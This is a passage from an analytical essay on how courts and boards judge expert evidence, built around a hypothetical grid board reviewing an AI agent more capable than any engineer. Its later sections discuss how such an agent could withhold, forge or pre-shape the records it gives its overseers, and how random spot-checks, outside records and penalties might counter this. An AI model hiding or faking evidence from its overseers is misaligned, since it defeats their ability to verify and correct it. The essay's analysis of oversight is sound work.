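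For *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff sent 144 Florida judges the facts of a sexual harassment case and a description of a psychologist's study that one side wanted to use as evidence. Some judges read about a sound study. Others read about a study that lacked a control group, contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or used an assistant who knew which result the researcher expected. The descriptions also varied in whether the study had passed peer review. Neither the flaws nor the peer review significantly affected whether the judges would admit the evidence.

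But only about 17% of the judges would have admitted it. About 36 judges read each version of the study, so only about six per version would have admitted it, and the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The judges also worked alone from a written summary, whereas in court an opposing lawyer would have had a strong incentive to point out a missing control group. The result is therefore better evidence that judges don't notice flaws without help than that they can't understand them.

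Other studies in Dillon's survey had similar findings. Federal judges who assessed psychological testimony in age discrimination cases responded little to the quality of its peer-reviewed support and preferred to ask whether it was generally accepted. In another study, judges cited the *Daubert* criteria in only 8% of exclusions; they more often found that the testimony was irrelevant or the witness unqualified. Judges may not openly give up on assessing the science. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against a trial judge who had let in expert testimony about a diet product after saying that he lacked the scientific knowledge to assess it. The survey suggests that other judges commonly lack such knowledge too but rarely say so.

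### Hired experts and neutral ones

The parties choose and pay most experts, which may bias the experts' opinions. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The difference was greatest on a psychopathy checklist that leaves a good deal to the scorer's judgment, reaching 0.85 standard deviations for one offender. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give that offender a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the hiring side had no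 effect. The differences were smaller on the other measure, which mostly counts facts such as age and previous convictions.

The researchers assigned the experts to sides, so lawyers could not shop for a sympathetic one as they do in real trials, where the gap is probably wider. The more a question depends on judgment rather than counting, the more room there is for this bias, and questions about what a grid operator should have done depend heavily on judgment.

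Rule 706 already lets federal judges appoint a neutral expert on their own initiative, much as Hand wanted, and tell the jury that the court appointed the expert. But when Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges in the early 1990s, only about one in five of the 431 who replied had ever used this power, and roughly half of those had used it only once. Judges often realized they needed help only shortly before trial, and many were reluctant to interfere with how the parties presented their cases. When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's view. Appointing a neutral expert removes the bias that Murrie and colleagues measured, but in practice it also leaves the decision to the expert.

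Dillon proposes a permanent office of scientists within the federal courts, with legal authority to settle scientific questions before trial. This would work for toxicology, where the courts could recruit people as knowledgeable as the parties' witnesses. But to review the grid agent, the office could recruit only engineers who understand the grid less well than the agent does.

### AI output without a witness

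The operator might offer the board the agent's simulation of the blackout without an engineer to vouch for it. In federal court, it is unclear whether Rule 702 would apply to that simulation. The rule covers an expert who relies on AI, but a party might instead introduce the output directly, or through a technician who ran the system but knows nothing about how it works. Furman's committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap by holding the output to the same reliability requirements as a human expert's testimony.

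The proposed rule is not in force and may never be. It was open to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. The ACLU and others told the committee that prosecutors were already using AI output without experts, while other commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Many commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. On May 7, 2026, the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence but decided to consult technical experts before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years away at the earliest. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the committee met again in Boston on October 15 and began with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"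 the AI project.

The redraft still shows what experienced judges would want to know. It would ordinarily require a human expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. Furman's committee recognised that sometimes nobody can explain this, and its draft note advises courts to exclude such output in most cases. The party offering the output could still get it admitted by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. Under the note, courts should also ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether it was validated in circumstances similar to those of the case.

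Validation would let a court rely on a system that nobody in the courtroom understands, as people rely on a thermometer. But it works only where testers can establish the right answers. They can check a facial recognition program against photographs of people whose identity they know. To validate the agent's blackout simulation, they would need records of evenings when the grid collapsed, and a region may have had only one or two in living memory. They could test the simulation on smaller faults, which are common, but it might be accurate on those and wrong about a cascade.

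### Brewer's argument

Scott Brewer, a legal philosopher, drew a harsh conclusion from all this in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). As Dillon reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A court may base a decision on a finding of fact only if it reached the finding in a way that is not arbitrary. A judge who tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red would be acting wrongly even if the coin happened to be right.
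2. When experts disagree about a scientific fact, a lay adjudicator must choose which of them to believe.
3. Lay adjudicators cannot choose by weighing the scientific arguments, because they don't understand them.
4. They must therefore rely on something else: general rules of reasoning, the expert's demeanour, or the expert's credentials and reputation.
5. None of these picks out the better expert when both are sincere and about equally well credentialed.
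6. In such cases the choice is on average no better than a coin toss, so a decision that depends on it is not justified.

Brewer defends the fifth premise by examining each proxy in turn. A novice can use general reasoning to catch an expert who contradicts himself, but someone who doesn't know statistics will miss most errors in a statistical analysis. A confident manner has no particular connection with being right. Credentials are better evidence, but a novice needs a reason to trust whoever awarded them, then a reason to trust whoever vouches for the awarders, and so on. Even if the novice can sensibly stop at a well-known university, both sides can usually hire a professor, so credentials often won't show which expert to believe.

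Experiments support the fourth premise, at least when testimony is difficult. Joel Cooper and colleagues found in 1996 that mock jurors relied on an expert's credentials when the testimony was highly complex, but that the credentials made little difference when the same evidence was given in plain language. The jurors apparently tried to follow the argument and turned to the expert's credentials when they could not.

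That finding also suggests a weakness in the third premise. Understanding comes in degrees, and an adjudicator who cannot do the science may still follow enough of it to see that one expert never answered the main objection. The grid board's members know power systems in general and are not novices in Brewer's sense. Researchers can also measure whether lay adjudicators do no better than a coin toss, and studies of how often judges and juries reach the right verdict bear directly on this. But the argument gets stronger as the gap in understanding widens, because the adjudicator can follow less of the substance.

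Brewer proposes that the same person wear "two hats", having both legal authority and scientific training. Dillon replies that no judge could be trained in every science that comes to court. A specialist board like the one for the grid avoids that difficulty, but it cannot appoint a human member as capable as the agent.

### What a novice can go on

The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful. In *Experts* (2001), he set out five kinds of evidence a layperson can reasonably use to decide which of two rival experts to trust: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records. A wide capability gap weakens some of these much more than others.

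Of the evidence a board can use to judge between experts, their arguments lose the most value when an AI agent much more capable than the board is making them. Goldman accepts that novices often cannot judge an argument on its merits, but thinks they can notice how the exchange goes. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other keeps changing the subject, that is some evidence about who knows more. But it is good evidence only if experts argue well because they are right. The AI agent might be able to argue convincingly for either side, in which case its performance would be evidence of its capability, which the board already knew about, and not of whether it was right.

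Agreement between experts is evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose the board thinks it equally likely that the disconnection was necessary or unnecessary. If an engineer who is right 80% of the time says it was necessary, the board should be 80% confident that it was. If a second engineer, equally accurate and working independently, says the same, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the board should be about 94% confident. But if the second engineer only repeats what the first one says, the board should remain 80% confident, even if a hundred more engineers do the same. Engineers who all worked from the agent's own analysis would be repeating it in much the same way.

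Degrees, licences and professional reputations are appraisals that have to come from someone competent to make them. A university can certify an engineer because its professors know more engineering than its students. If an agent outperforms every engineer, people can certify that it passed the tests they were able to set, but its skill beyond those tests goes unexamined.

Evidence about a witness's interests is more reliable, because the board needs no engineering knowledge to discover that she earns most of her income from the operator. The experiment by Murrie and colleagues shows why that matters. When the witness is an AI system, the board can still ask who built it and who stands to lose from an adverse finding. But any leanings the system has may come from its training and leave no record comparable to an invoice.

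Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. A novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculations but can see whether an eclipse happens on the day the astronomer predicted. This kind of evidence loses little of its value when the judge knows much less than the expert. On the other evenings of the winter, the agent forecast demand and the load on each line, and the meters recorded what happened. The board could have somebody compare the two without understanding how the agent made its forecasts. A good record would be a reason to trust the agent's reading of the grid. It would be weaker evidence about whether a blackout was coming, because the disconnection removed the chance to find out.

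The board can rely on checkable predictions and, to some extent, on what it learns about interests. It can use agreement and appraisals only if there is a community of experts who know enough and think for themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions even this much for ordinary disputes between human experts. It agrees with Goldman that novices should not try to settle the technical question themselves, but doubts that judging the witnesses instead will reliably leave them with better-justified beliefs. That seems too pessimistic where predictions have publicly come true or failed, though many lawsuits involve no such predictions.

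### Educating the adjudicator or deferring to the experts

Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller, in *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), argued that courts must choose between having an expert teach the jury enough to reach its own conclusion and having the expert state a conclusion for the jury to defer to. They preferred teaching, because a jury is supposed to reach its decision by reasoning about the evidence. Jurors who defer are only choosing which expert to follow, and Brewer would add that they have little basis for that choice.

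Critics doubt that a few days of testimony can make up for years of training. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, whose work Dillon uses, argue that much of what specialists know is tacit. Specialists learn it by working with one another, and reading can't replace that experience. An experienced controller may sense that a reading is wrong long before she can explain why. But jurors only need to understand one disputed point, which is often much easier than understanding the whole field.

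Education therefore works best for matters that are hard to discover but easy to check. For example, a witness could teach the board members what they needed to know about the rerouting plan in an afternoon. Education works worst when the conclusion rests on many small considerations, none of them decisive. The agent may be the best available teacher of how this grid behaves, but a board taught by the agent would probably also learn any mistakes the agent had made.

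Edward Cheng takes the opposite side in *The Consensus Rule* (2022), arguing that judges and jurors should stop deciding scientific questions altogether. In a case like Joiner's, the jury would decide whether the relevant scientists believe that PCBs cause lung cancer, and would then have to accept the scientists' view. This goes further than *Frye*, under which general acceptance only gets the evidence into court and the jury can still reject it. The proposal is attractive because what a group believes is an ordinary fact, which laypeople can establish from review articles, surveys and the statements of professional bodies. The judges in the Gatowski survey did best on this sort of question.

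The old difficulties with *Frye* would return, and they would matter more because the answer would now bind the jury. A court would have to define the community and decide how much agreement amounts to a consensus. Dillon points out that a threshold of 90% would exclude much well-supported science, while a low one would admit weak methods. On new questions, there may be no consensus. A court that deferred would also give up the power Hand used in *The T. J. Hooper*, when he held that an entire trade could be behind the times.

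Cheng's rule is easiest to apply to general questions, such as whether a chemical causes a disease, because scientists study those whether or not there is a lawsuit. Engineers as a group have no view on whether line 14 would have failed at 6:40 on a particular winter evening. The board could find out what engineers agree on about how grids usually collapse, but it would still have to apply that to the agent's readings, and much of the disagreement is likely to be about how to do so.

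Both reforms also need experts who are independent of the party under review, whether to do the teaching or to form the consensus. A lack of independence was part of the problem in *People v. Williams*, the New York DNA case. The city's medical examiner had developed a program for interpreting mixed DNA samples and controlled access to it. The state's highest court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the program, and it would not accept approval from within the laboratory that built it as a substitute for outside scrutiny. An AI agent's developer could be in the same position if it employs the only people who have studied the agent closely.

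Adjudicators can check whether an expert's research was independent without understanding the science. When *Daubert* went back to the appeals court in 1995, Judge Alex Kozinski gave weight to whether the experts had done their research before the lawsuit and for reasons unrelated to it. The grid board could likewise ask whether, before that evening, anyone outside the operator and the developer had studied how the agent disconnects homes. If nobody had, the board could commission a study, but the engineers it hired would have to start from the agent's logs.

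## How often lay judges are right, and what their errors do to conduct

If Brewer is right, a lay adjudicator choosing between two equally credible experts does no better than a coin toss. Medical malpractice is the best place to test this, because researchers can ask other doctors to review the same treatment and compare their opinions with how the claim ended. They can count two kinds of mistake. A false exoneration is a finding that unreasonable care was reasonable, and *p* is its probability when the care was unreasonable. A false blame is a finding that reasonable care was unreasonable, and *q* is its probability when the care was reasonable. A coin toss would make both probabilities 50%.

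### Doctors review the claims again

In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had physicians re-examine 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers read the insurer's file and the medical records, spent about an hour and a half on each claim, and rated on a six-point scale how likely a medical error was to have caused the injury. A score of four or more counted as an error.

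Of the 889 claims in which an error had caused an injury, 653 (73%) ended in a payment to the patient. Of the 515 in which there was an injury but no error, 370 (72%) ended without payment. So *p* is about 27% and *q* about 28%, far from perfect but much better than chance. The share of claims paid rose steadily with the reviewers' confidence that there had been an error, from 19% where there was little or no evidence of one to 84% where it was virtually certain.

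However, lay people decided few of these claims. Only 15% ended in a trial verdict, and insurers and lawyers settled or dropped the rest, usually with medical advice. Their negotiations partly reflect what they expect a jury to do, but this is indirect evidence about juries. At trial, courts found against the doctor in only 11 of the 117 cases that involved no error (9%), but they cleared the doctor in 52 of the 91 cases that did involve one (57%).

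Philip Peters's *Doctors & Juries* (2007) reviewed three decades of research on malpractice trials. Doctors won 80 to 90% of the jury trials in which other physicians thought the evidence of negligence was weak, about 70% of the close cases, and 50% of those in which the evidence was strong. The juries' errors mostly favoured doctors. Peters found that doctors and their hired experts were more successful than patients and their experts at persuading juries to disagree with independent reviewers.

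Doctors also do well in negotiations. Peters (2007) reports in *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements* that between 35 and 60% of toss-up claims end with no payment. He suggests that the defence has better access to information, more experienced lawyers, an easier time finding expert witnesses and more tolerance for risk. An AI agent that wrote the logs and can explain them fluently would have an extreme information advantage. A wider capability gap would therefore probably increase false exonerations more than false blame, although the malpractice figures don't show this directly.

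The 50% figure also needs care, because the strong claims that reach trial are not typical. Insurers settle most claims they expect to lose, so they may fight a strong one only when they have noticed a weakness in it. In the sample Studdert and colleagues reviewed, 23% of claims without an error went to a verdict, compared with 10% of those with one.

### How far the reviews can serve as the truth

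All these error rates are measured against the judgments of reviewing physicians, but physicians often disagree with one another. Studdert and colleagues had a second physician review about a tenth of the files without seeing the first review. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers scored 0.63 on whether there had been an error. If the first and second reviewers found errors at the same rate, they agreed in roughly 83% of files. The score was 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. Peters cites research in which physicians diagnosing physical illness disagreed 23 to 34% of the time.

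Suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers would then disagree in 18% of cases, which is close to the observed figure. A court that never made a mistake would still disagree with a single reviewer in 10% of cases. The malpractice system disagreed with the reviewer in 27% of cases overall. If its mistakes were independent of the reviewer's, it would have been wrong in about 21% of cases.

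Other problems with the reviews are harder to correct for. The reviewers knew how each claim had ended, because removing this information from the files was impractical. They were told to ignore it, but it may still have influenced their ratings and made the system look more accurate than it was. Physicians are also reluctant to condemn colleagues. In an experiment Peters describes, only 30% of physicians said the patient should be compensated in cases that a panel of senior physicians had judged clearly negligent. Some payments counted as false blame may therefore have been deserved.

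Even this rough measurement was possible only because other doctors understand the work about as well as the doctor who was sued. A board reviewing an agent that outperforms every engineer may not know its own *p* and *q*, even roughly.

### Judging with knowledge of the outcome

Hindsight pushes adjudicators in the opposite direction, towards blame. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether this affects findings of negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. Keeping an operator at the bridge through the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood the operator could have prevented would do $1 million of damage. The precaution was therefore worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a flood exceeded 10%.

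Some students heard the evidence as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others heard essentially the same six witnesses at a trial, after the city had decided against hiring the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of the planners, 24% would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one. In one version of the trial, the judge warned the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. This made almost no difference, as 56% of those jurors found the city liable, compared with 58% in the ordinary version.

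The students decided alone instead of deliberating as a real jury would, and nobody told the jurors that the bakery had to prove its case. Deciding whether to spend money may also feel different from deciding whom to blame. These differences could explain part of the gap, but the jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, as we would expect from hindsight bias.

Learning from an outcome is sometimes reasonable. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically when an outcome is evidence about the quality of a decision. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 70% chance that the yearly flood risk is 5% and a 30% chance that it is 20%. Her overall estimate is 9.5%, just too low to justify the operator. After a flood in the first winter, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence) raises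 her estimate to about 14.5%, and the operator now looks worthwhile.

Whether she should then blame the city depends on what the city knew. If it was as uncertain as she was, she should disregard the flood, because the city could not have known it would happen. If the city had much better information, the flood is some evidence that this information was alarming. A judge who understands the risk less well than the party being judged therefore has more reason to consider the outcome, but also more difficulty telling how much weight it deserves.

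A judge looking back could fault the grid agent whichever way it decided. The danger may look exaggerated if the agent disconnects homes and no blackout follows, and it will look obvious if the agent waits and the grid collapses.

### Complex evidence and trained judges

Professional judges with some training in the subject might do better than juries. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, studied 714 American competition-law decisions from 1996 to 2006. They classed a case as complex if the decision used any of 14 terms such as "regression" or "game theory". They treated an appeal as a sign that the judge may have made a mistake, since the parties usually hire economists who can tell them whether the judge misunderstood the economics.

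Parties appealed 50.5% of the decisions in complex cases and 26.2% of those in simple ones. The difference shrank to about 11 percentage points once Baye and Wright allowed for the year, the court, the type of case and the type of plaintiff. In simple cases, the appeal rate was about 10 points lower for judges who had attended a short course in basic economics than for judges who had not. In complex cases, the training had no detectable effect. Previous experience of competition cases made no significant difference either.

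An appeal is an imperfect sign of error, because a losing party has more reason to appeal when more money is at stake, and complex cases probably involve more money. Baye and Wright could not measure the stakes directly, but appeal courts reversed 27.7% of the complex decisions that reached them and 18.6% of the simple ones, so the stakes probably don't fully explain the difference in appeals. The evidence about training is weaker. Trained judges wrote only 97 of the decisions, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit in complex cases. Still, a short course might plausibly help a judge who finds the statistics slightly too hard and do little for one who cannot follow them at all.

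### When a penalty deters

These errors matter beyond the individual case because people behave partly according to what they expect an adjudicator to find. Suppose a party gains *B* by behaving unreasonably and pays a penalty *F* if the adjudicator blames it. (In Hand's formula, *B* was the cost of a precaution. The two are often the same amount, since what a careless party gains is usually the cost of the precaution it skipped.)

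If the party misbehaves, it escapes with probability *p* and pays with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it ends up with *B* − (1 − *p*)*F*. If it behaves well, it still pays with probability *q*, and on average ends up with −*qF*. It does better by behaving well when −*qF* is greater than *B* − (1 − *p*)*F*. Rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

*F*(1 − *p* − *q*) > *B*

This condition explains the 25% limit in Scott and Triantis's widget example. If the seller lost 75% of the time after using the cheaper veneer and 25% of the time after using the better one, the cheaper veneer would add $400 × 0.5 = $200 to its expected damages, exactly the amount it saved.

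With the error rates from all the malpractice claims, 0.45*F* must exceed *B*, so the penalty has to be at least 2.2 times what the party gained. The penalty must be larger at trial, where *p* is higher. The last row of the table uses figures from Day on Torts' *Surprise! Juries Favor Doctors*, a law blog post about Peters's research. In that study, a New Jersey insurer had physicians rate claims as they came in, and patients won 42% of the indefensible cases and 21% of the defensible ones.

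| Source of the error rates | *p* | *q* | 1 − *p* − *q* | Penalty needed per $1 of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studdert and colleagues, all claims | 0.265 | 0.282 | 0.453 | $2.21 |
| Studdert and colleagues, verdicts only | 0.571 | 0.094 | 0.335 | $2.99 |
| *Doctors & Juries*, strong and weak cases | 0.50 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.30–0.40 | $2.50–$3.33 |
| Day on Torts, New Jersey | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | $4.76 |

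The necessary penalty grows very quickly as *p* + *q* approaches 1. If a wider capability gap raised *p* to 0.70 and left *q* at 0.25, the penalty would have to be 20 times the gain, which might be more than the party owns. When *p* + *q* equals 1, the party is equally likely to pay whatever it does, so no penalty deters it. This is true of a board that tosses a coin, approves everything (*p* = 1, *q* = 0) or condemns everything (*p* = 0, *q* = 1). The calculation assumes that good and bad conduct differ only in the verdicts they lead to. *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* (Sanchirico, 2001) shows that if misconduct also makes evidence more expensive to produce, a regulator may be able to deter it without learning what happened.

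Hindsight bias against specialists does not usefully offset leniency towards them. Suppose hindsight makes the adjudicator 10 percentage points more likely to blame careful and careless parties alike. Then *p* falls by 0.10 and *q* rises by 0.10, and the penalty deters exactly as well as before, because the adjudicator is harsher but no better at telling the two apart. Careful parties also pay the penalty more often.

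Large penalties also burden careful parties. If skipping a precaution saves a hospital $100,000, then at the error rates for all claims, it would take a penalty of about $221,000 to deter the hospital from skipping it. A hospital that took the precaution would still expect to pay about $62,000 per claim, and might stop offering the treatment.

The malpractice figures are only a rough guide to real incentives. Treating every payment as a finding of blame ignores its size, and insurers paid less on average when there had been no error ($313,205, compared with $521,560 when there had). Multiplying these amounts by the payment rates, a claim cost the defence an average of about $383,000 if there had been an error and $88,000 if there had not. The difference of $295,000 is 57% of the $521,560 payment, so the system separated good care from bad rather better than one would think from the figure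 of 0.45.

A much bigger problem is that most patients injured by negligence never make a claim, as Studdert and colleagues note. If only one in ten did, a negligent doctor's chance of having to pay would fall from 73% to about 7%, and the penalty would have to be almost 14 times the gain to deter negligence, even if nobody made an unfounded claim. Their sample also contained an unusually high share of paid claims (56%). Wong, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15*, found that 66% of 6,779 claims were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed. A grid board that automatically reviewed every disconnection would avoid the problem of missing claims, but it would also have to look for evenings when the agent should have disconnected homes and got away with not doing so.

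### Too much care as well as too little

If conduct is either good or bad, as the deterrence condition assumes, errors can only weaken the incentive to behave well. In practice, people choose how much care to take, and more care usually makes blame less likely. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty about the verdict can then lead people to take too much care as well as too little.

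Uncertainty about how conduct will be judged has two opposing effects. A careless party may escape blame, which weakens its reason to be careful. But a party that takes proper care may still be blamed, so it has a reason to take extra care to lower that risk. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the chance of blame falls as care increases.

In the following invented example, a party pays for all the harm if the court blames it. The last two columns give the chance of blame and the party's total expected cost, including what it spends on care.

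| Level of care | Spending on care | Expected harm | Court slightly unpredictable | Court very unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0 | $100,000 | 90%: $90,000 | 40%: $40,000 |
| Medium | $30,000 | $40,000 | 35%: $44,000 | 30%: $42,000 |
| High | $40,000 | $34,000 | 5%: $41,700 | 25%: $48,500 |

Medium care is best for society because care and harm together cost $70,000, compared with $100,000 for low care and $74,000 for high care. If the court always recognised medium care as sufficient, the party would choose it and pay only $30,000. When the court is slightly unpredictable, the party chooses high care. This costs an extra $10,000 and prevents only $6,000 of harm, but it also makes the party much less likely to be blamed. Surgeons who took X-rays chiefly to protect themselves in court did something similar. When the court is very unpredictable, care affects the verdict so little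 that the party chooses low care.

Uncertainty can harm a party even when it barely changes how much care the party takes. Baker and Raskolnikov point out in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a greater risk of disapproval hurts a party that had already chosen its best level of care, and that adjusting the level recovers little of the loss. They think this helps explain why large companies lobby for clear rules, even if those rules are less favourable to them.

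Craswell and Calfee considered correcting these incentives by changing either the damages or the legal standard. In the example, doubling the damages works when the court is very unpredictable, because medium care then costs the party $54,000, less than low care ($80,000) or high care ($57,000). When the court is only slightly unpredictable, doubling the damages leaves the party taking too much care, and the court should halve them instead. To choose between these corrections, a court has to know how strongly its verdicts depend on the care people actually took.

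## Evidence supplied by the party under review

An adjudicator can judge how carefully a party acted only from the evidence, and in the grid case the agent supplies most of it. The agent might leave out records that look bad or forge ones that look good. It might also have decided, long before the emergency, what the system would record. Economists have mostly modelled these powers one at a time, and an adjudicator needs a different defence against each.

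### Leaving things out

An adjudicator can do well against a party that withholds evidence but never lies. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) makes this argument, and Sanchirico illustrates it with a number between one and ten. The party knows that the number is three and wants the adjudicator to think it is as high as possible. The party may report a range instead of the exact number, but the range must contain three. The adjudicator announces that it will assume the lowest number in the range. Reporting "between two and five" would then count as two, so the party does best with a range that starts at three, such as "between three and ten". The adjudicator learns the number without any expertise, because it only has to know which answer would be worst for the party. This fails if the party can lie, because it will then report ten.

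Honest parties may reveal themselves even without such an announcement. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) explains why. Suppose many parties each have a number from one to ten and can prove what it is. Those with a ten will prove it, since the adjudicator would otherwise assume their number was lower. Anyone who stays silent must then have a nine or less, so those with a nine will prove it too, and so on down to one.

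This reasoning assumes that an agent with a higher number always gets a better response, which is not true when the board can only clear or condemn. Suppose the board clears any agent whose number it expects to be at least five, and all numbers from one to ten are equally common. The average is 5.5, so if no agent proves its number, the board clears everyone, and even an agent with a ten has no reason to offer proof. A board that starts out trusting the agent therefore needs to say in advance that it will count missing evidence against the agent.

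Assuming the worst is unfair when a record may be missing for an innocent reason, such as a broken sensor. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe Ronald Dye's model of this, in which the party has proof only some of the time. The adjudicator then has to value silence at the average for everyone who would be silent, including those who have no proof and those who are hiding it. If the numbers from one to ten are equally likely and proof exists half the time, silence is worth about 4.6. An agent with a three hides its proof and gains about 1.6 points. If proof exists 90% of the time, silence is worth only about 2.9, and only agents with a one or a two gain by hiding their proof.

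The more reliable the recorders are, the more an agent's failure to supply a record counts against it. But the board has to know how reliable they are, and the agent may understand better than the board why a sensor failed, or may have caused the failure itself. Courts can also penalise a party for failing to keep records it should have kept.

People are often not suspicious enough when someone withholds information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers who had to act on it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. A grid board would get little feedback, since it reviews few disconnections and rarely finds out what a missing record contained.

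### Who holds which record

Bull and Watson (2004), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, note that a court acts on what the parties choose to submit, so it matters who holds each document. In their example, a debtor who has paid can produce a receipt, and a creditor whose debtor did not pay can produce the bank's notice that the cheque bounced. Either party can also find a friend to testify in their favour regardless of what happened, so the friends' testimony proves nothing. The receipt and the notice are useful because each is held by the party who wants to show it; if only the debtor had the notice, the court would never see it.

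Suppose the grid agent's log shows that it ignored a warning. If nobody else has a copy, a penalty for producing the log is useless because the agent can withhold it. The board should demand a record that exists only if the agent behaved well, such as confirmation from a neighbouring operator that the agent asked to buy power before disconnecting anyone. The board can then treat a missing confirmation as a failure to ask. According to Bull and Watson, a court could avoid much of this problem by forcing parties to hand over everything, but they think this is usually infeasible.

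An agent could also hand over far more than the board can read. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a solution by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, in which the adjudicator waits for the party to make a claim and then asks for a randomly chosen part of the proof. Suppose a party deserves $1 only if it has two particular documents, and the adjudicator can look at just one. A party that claims to have both must produce whichever one the adjudicator picks or pay a $10 fine. If it has only one, it gains $1 half the time and loses $10 half the time, an average loss of $4.50, so it does better not to make the claim.

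The grid board could have the agent state that all 5,000 of its readings support its account, and then demand the original sensor data for 50 of them chosen at random. If the agent could not back up 250 of the readings (5%), the board would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one of them. If the agent's case depended on a single false reading, the board would have only a 1% chance of catching it.

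Being able to withhold evidence can also change how a party acts in the first place. In another of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, a manager chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. The manager cares only about the company's share price before the outcome becomes public. If investors expect the safe project, they value a company that discloses nothing at 4. Suppose the manager secretly gambles and has a 50% chance of obtaining proof of the result. The manager can then show investors a 6 and hide a 0, so the share price averages 4.5, although the gamble is worth only 3 on average. An agent that controlled its own records might also prefer actions whose successes are easy to prove and whose failures leave little trace.

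### Forging the evidence

Sanchirico borrowed Milgrom and Roberts's title for his 2001 article but added "and Potentially Dishonest" before "Parties". In his main example, a regulator wants a firm to comply with a regulation, and complying costs the firm $100,000. The regulator can't see what the firm did and relies entirely on what the firm presents at a hearing. Producing the required evidence costs the firm $20,000 if it complied and $140,000 if it has to fake it. The $120,000 difference is the evidence cost gap, the extra amount a party that misbehaved must spend to produce the same evidence.

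The regulator announces a fine of $130,000 for any firm that fails to present the evidence. A firm that complied presents it and spends $120,000 in total. A firm that did not comply would rather pay the fine than spend $140,000 on a fake, so complying is $10,000 cheaper.

In this version, the regulator can tell which firms complied by seeing which ones present the evidence. Sanchirico's result is that it doesn't need to, because the cost of faking evidence can deter noncompliance even when the fake would succeed. Suppose the fine is $150,000. A firm that did not comply will fake the evidence, because cheating costs $140,000, and the regulator won't be able to tell it from a firm that complied. But the firm will comply in the first place, because that costs only $120,000.

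The regulator in this example still knows that every firm complied, so Sanchirico adds firms for which compliance costs $125,000. Faking evidence costs only $120,000 more than producing genuine evidence, so these firms cheat while the others comply. All of them present the same evidence, and the regulator never learns which firms cheated. Letting these firms cheat may even be the right outcome if their compliance is not worth $125,000 to society.

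If evidence costs the same whether or not a firm complied, the hearing gives firms no reason to comply. When the evidence costs $50, every firm presents it. When it costs $1 million, every firm pays the fine instead. In both cases, a firm saves $100,000 by not complying. Sanchirico proves that this holds generally, and that firms will comply if noncompliance raises the cost of evidence by more than the cost of complying and the regulator sets the right fine.

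Sanchirico keeps the cost of faking evidence fixed. To show what happens when faking gets cheaper, the last two rows of this table extend his example to a firm that can fake the evidence for $110,000.

| Cost of faking | Fine | Total cost of complying | Total cost of not complying | Does the firm comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140,000 | $130,000 | $120,000 | $130,000 (pays the fine) | Yes |
| $140,000 | $150,000 | $120,000 | $140,000 (fakes) | Yes |
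| $110,000 | $150,000 | $120,000 | $110,000 (fakes) | No |
| $110,000 | $10 million | $120,000 | $110,000 (fakes) | No |

A cheating firm can always fake the evidence instead of paying the fine, so it never has to lose more than the cost of faking. Complying and proving it costs $120,000. If faking costs less than that, no fine for missing evidence, however large, can make the firm comply. Ordinary errors are less of a problem, because a larger penalty can compensate for them as long as *p* + *q* is below 1. That condition fails when every cheating firm fakes the evidence successfully, because *p* is then 1.

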